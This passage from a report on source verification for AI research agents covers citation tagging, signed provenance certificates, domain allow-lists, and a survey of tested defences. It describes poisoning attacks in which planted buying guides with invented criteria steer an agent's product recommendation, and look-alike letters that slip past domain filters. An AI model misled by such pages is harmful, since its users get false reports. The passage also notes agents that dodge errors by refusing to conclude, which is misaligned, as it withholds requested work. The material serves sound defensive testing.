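ScientistOne also tags each sentence that contains a number with the line of the experimental log it came from. Software compares the number in the sentence with the one in the log and accepts a difference of up to 5%. In the 15 papers, 627 of 639 numbers passed, and most of the 12 failures came from the software misreading items such as subscripts as results. A research agent could tag numbers from published papers in the same way, but it should require an exact match, because a 5% tolerance would catch 0.67 in place of 0.97 but miss the preprint's 0.95.

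ScientistOne removes the tags from the finished paper. A research agent would do better to leave them in or publish them alongside the paper, since readers need them most. Like the four measures, Chain-of-Evidence requires only that a cited work exists and fits its description, so a system that read an altered copy could still pass.

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes that publishers supply much of the record, using a text format for AI agents with a signed certificate built on C2PA. The certificate would contain the publisher's identity, a hash of the text, a list of the sources the text derives from and a statement of how far people supervised the writing. Each listed source would have its own certificate, so an agent could trace a claim back to its origin. Agents now have to infer where a claim was copied from using links and shared errors, and the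 certificates would save much of that work.

Publishers could still lie about their sources or their supervision. Bandara and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on deterrence, because a false statement would carry the publisher's signature and others could revoke the publisher's key. That deterrent is weak while C2PA software doesn't have to check for revoked certificates. The agent would also need its own record, since a publisher can't certify which file the agent read or what it concluded.

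### Limiting research to chosen sites

Users can avoid some bad copies by telling an agent where to look. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* explains that a user can list sites before starting. The agent searches only those sites unless full-web search is on, in which case it gives them more weight but also searches the rest of the web. The finished report includes a list of the sources used and a history of the research.

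Anthropic gives developers similar controls. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, a request can list allowed domains or blocked domains, but not both. Subdomains are included automatically. An entry for web search can include a path to limit it to one part of a site, but the tool that fetches whole pages matches only on the domain, so an entry with a path never matches there. A 2025 copy of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* lists paths as supported. A developer who followed that stale copy could allow a university's library pages by path and find that the agent couldn't open any of them.

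Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* describes how a user can review and change the research plan before the agent starts. The Decoder's *Google launches Deep Research and Deep Research Max agents* reports that developers can connect the agent to their own data sources and shut off web access.

A list of allowed sites would have kept out sciencedirects.com, the clone with an extra "s". It would not keep out a fraudster who has bought a journal's expired domain, or a false comment on an allowed forum. Allowing a whole university domain also lets in personal pages, where Davis found many copies of retracted articles that weren't marked as retracted. Anthropic warns that look-alike letters, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of the Latin one, can get past domain filters.

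If a strict list contains only the journal's site, the agent may be able to read only the abstract, and it can't check the registries that record retractions. A list for medical questions should therefore include Crossref, PubMed and a trusted repository. For most research, giving chosen sites more weight and checking everything else seems better than blocking the rest of the web.

None of these settings creates a full provenance record. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, for instance, returns each cited page's address, title and up to 150 characters of its text. It doesn't list a hash or a version, so a developer who wants those has to download the file separately.

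### Defences that researchers have tested

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, reviewed 34 studies of attacks and defences for search and research agents. Only 14 tested any defence. Eight of those dealt with retrieval, eight with weighing evidence, six with writing the report and four with planning searches, and some covered several stages. More than half of the 14 relied on instructions to the model or on detecting suspicious text. No study ran a full poisoning attack on a commercial deep research product. The count of 14 may be slightly low, since the survey appears to list Zhu and colleagues' planted-document study as testing no defence, although that study tested two.

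The survey lists defences such as scoring sources by authority, filtering out hidden instructions, and checking that citations support claims, but it doesn't include comparing a copy with the publisher's file or a registered hash. So there is good evidence for the facts behind those comparisons, such as that a changed byte changes a hash, but little evidence of how much they improve an agent's reports. Luo and colleagues do recommend a closely related check for future work, fetching cited pages again from an independent location and comparing the results.

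The researchers also tested four defences against an attack that changes the criteria an agent uses to compare products. They invented products in 20 categories and gave the agent a small set of web pages about them. One planted page was an otherwise sensible buying guide that included a made-up criterion, such as a "Transient Load Stability Index" for portable power stations. Other planted pages ranked the attacker's product first on that criterion. Agents often searched for the new criterion, found those pages and changed their recommendation.

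| Defence | Recommended the attacker's product under attack | Recommended the best product without an attack | Tokens per run without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 100% | 10,400 |
| Detecting hidden instructions | 20.0% | 100% | 17,600 |
| Keeping searches close to the question | 20.0% | 100% | 10,300 |
| Telling the agent to cross-check | 8.8% | 86.2% | 10,700 |
| Tagging where ideas came from | 15.0% | 100% | 10,500 |

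The instruction to cross-check helped most, but partly because the agent more often gave no recommendation. It did so in 12.5% of runs without an attack.

The tagging defence is similar to a provenance record. If the agent searches for a term that only one site has used, the software marks the pages it finds as depending on that site. The defence had a modest effect, which almost disappeared when the attacker put the made-up criterion on two sites. The record should still include "how found", because five pages about an invented index look independent until the record shows that the agent found them all by searching for a term from one buying guide. These results come from two inexpensive models and a few hundred pages, so the rates on the real web could be very different.

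### Testing an agent

The best way to find out whether an agent's checks work is to give it copies whose faults are known. A developer could build such a test as follows:

1. Choose articles published after the model's training data ends, and ask the model about them without any documents to make sure it can't answer from memory.
2. Make sound copies, some with a cover page or a download stamp, so that the test measures false alarms.
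3. Make altered copies by changing one important result. In half of them, change the interval, the p-value and the abstract to match.
4. Make degraded copies by printing and scanning, and stale ones from versions that predate a real correction or retraction.
5. Serve the files by intercepting the agent's requests, as Zhang and colleagues did, so that no false paper reaches the public web. Block some of the official copies, because paywalls do so in practice.
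6. Save the registries' answers as well as the pages, so that every agent faces the same conditions.

Luo and colleagues recommend reporting measures of outcome, process and cost. The outcome measure is whether the agent repeats the false figure in its finished report without expressing doubt. The process measure is whether the agent flagged the copy and fetched another. Process needs to be measured separately because an agent can recognise a bad document and still use it. They also recommend measuring quality without an attack, to detect agents that avoid errors by refusing to conclude anything.

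The developer should report each kind of copy separately. These invented results show why:

| Kind of copy | Number | Errors | Cost per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 200 | 10 wrongly flagged (5%) | 3 cents |
| Altered | 100 | 5 missed (5%) | 9 cents |
| Degraded | 100 | 12 missed (12%) | 8 cents |
| Stale | 100 | 30 missed (30%) | 2 cents |

The agent handled 443 of the 500 copies (89%) correctly, but it missed almost a third of the stale ones, perhaps because it rarely looked up an article's status. Reporting only the overall figure would hide this problem, which is also the easiest to fix.

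The test set has far more bad copies than an agent would normally meet, so it overstates both how often flags are right and how much checking costs. In the test, 253 of the 263 flags (96%) were right. If only 1% of copies in ordinary use were altered and the rest were sound, 16% of flags would be right at the same error rates. Checking cost an average of 5 cents per document in the test, but an agent that reads mostly sound copies would spend about 3 cents, or $1.20 for a 40-document report. For comparison, Anthropic charges one cent per web search, plus the cost of processing the results.

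A small test can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. If an agent misses none of 100 altered copies, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 copies without a miss. The altered copies should include some made by someone who knows which checks the agent runs, since a real forger could find out. Luo and colleagues found almost no tests of that kind among the studies they reviewed.
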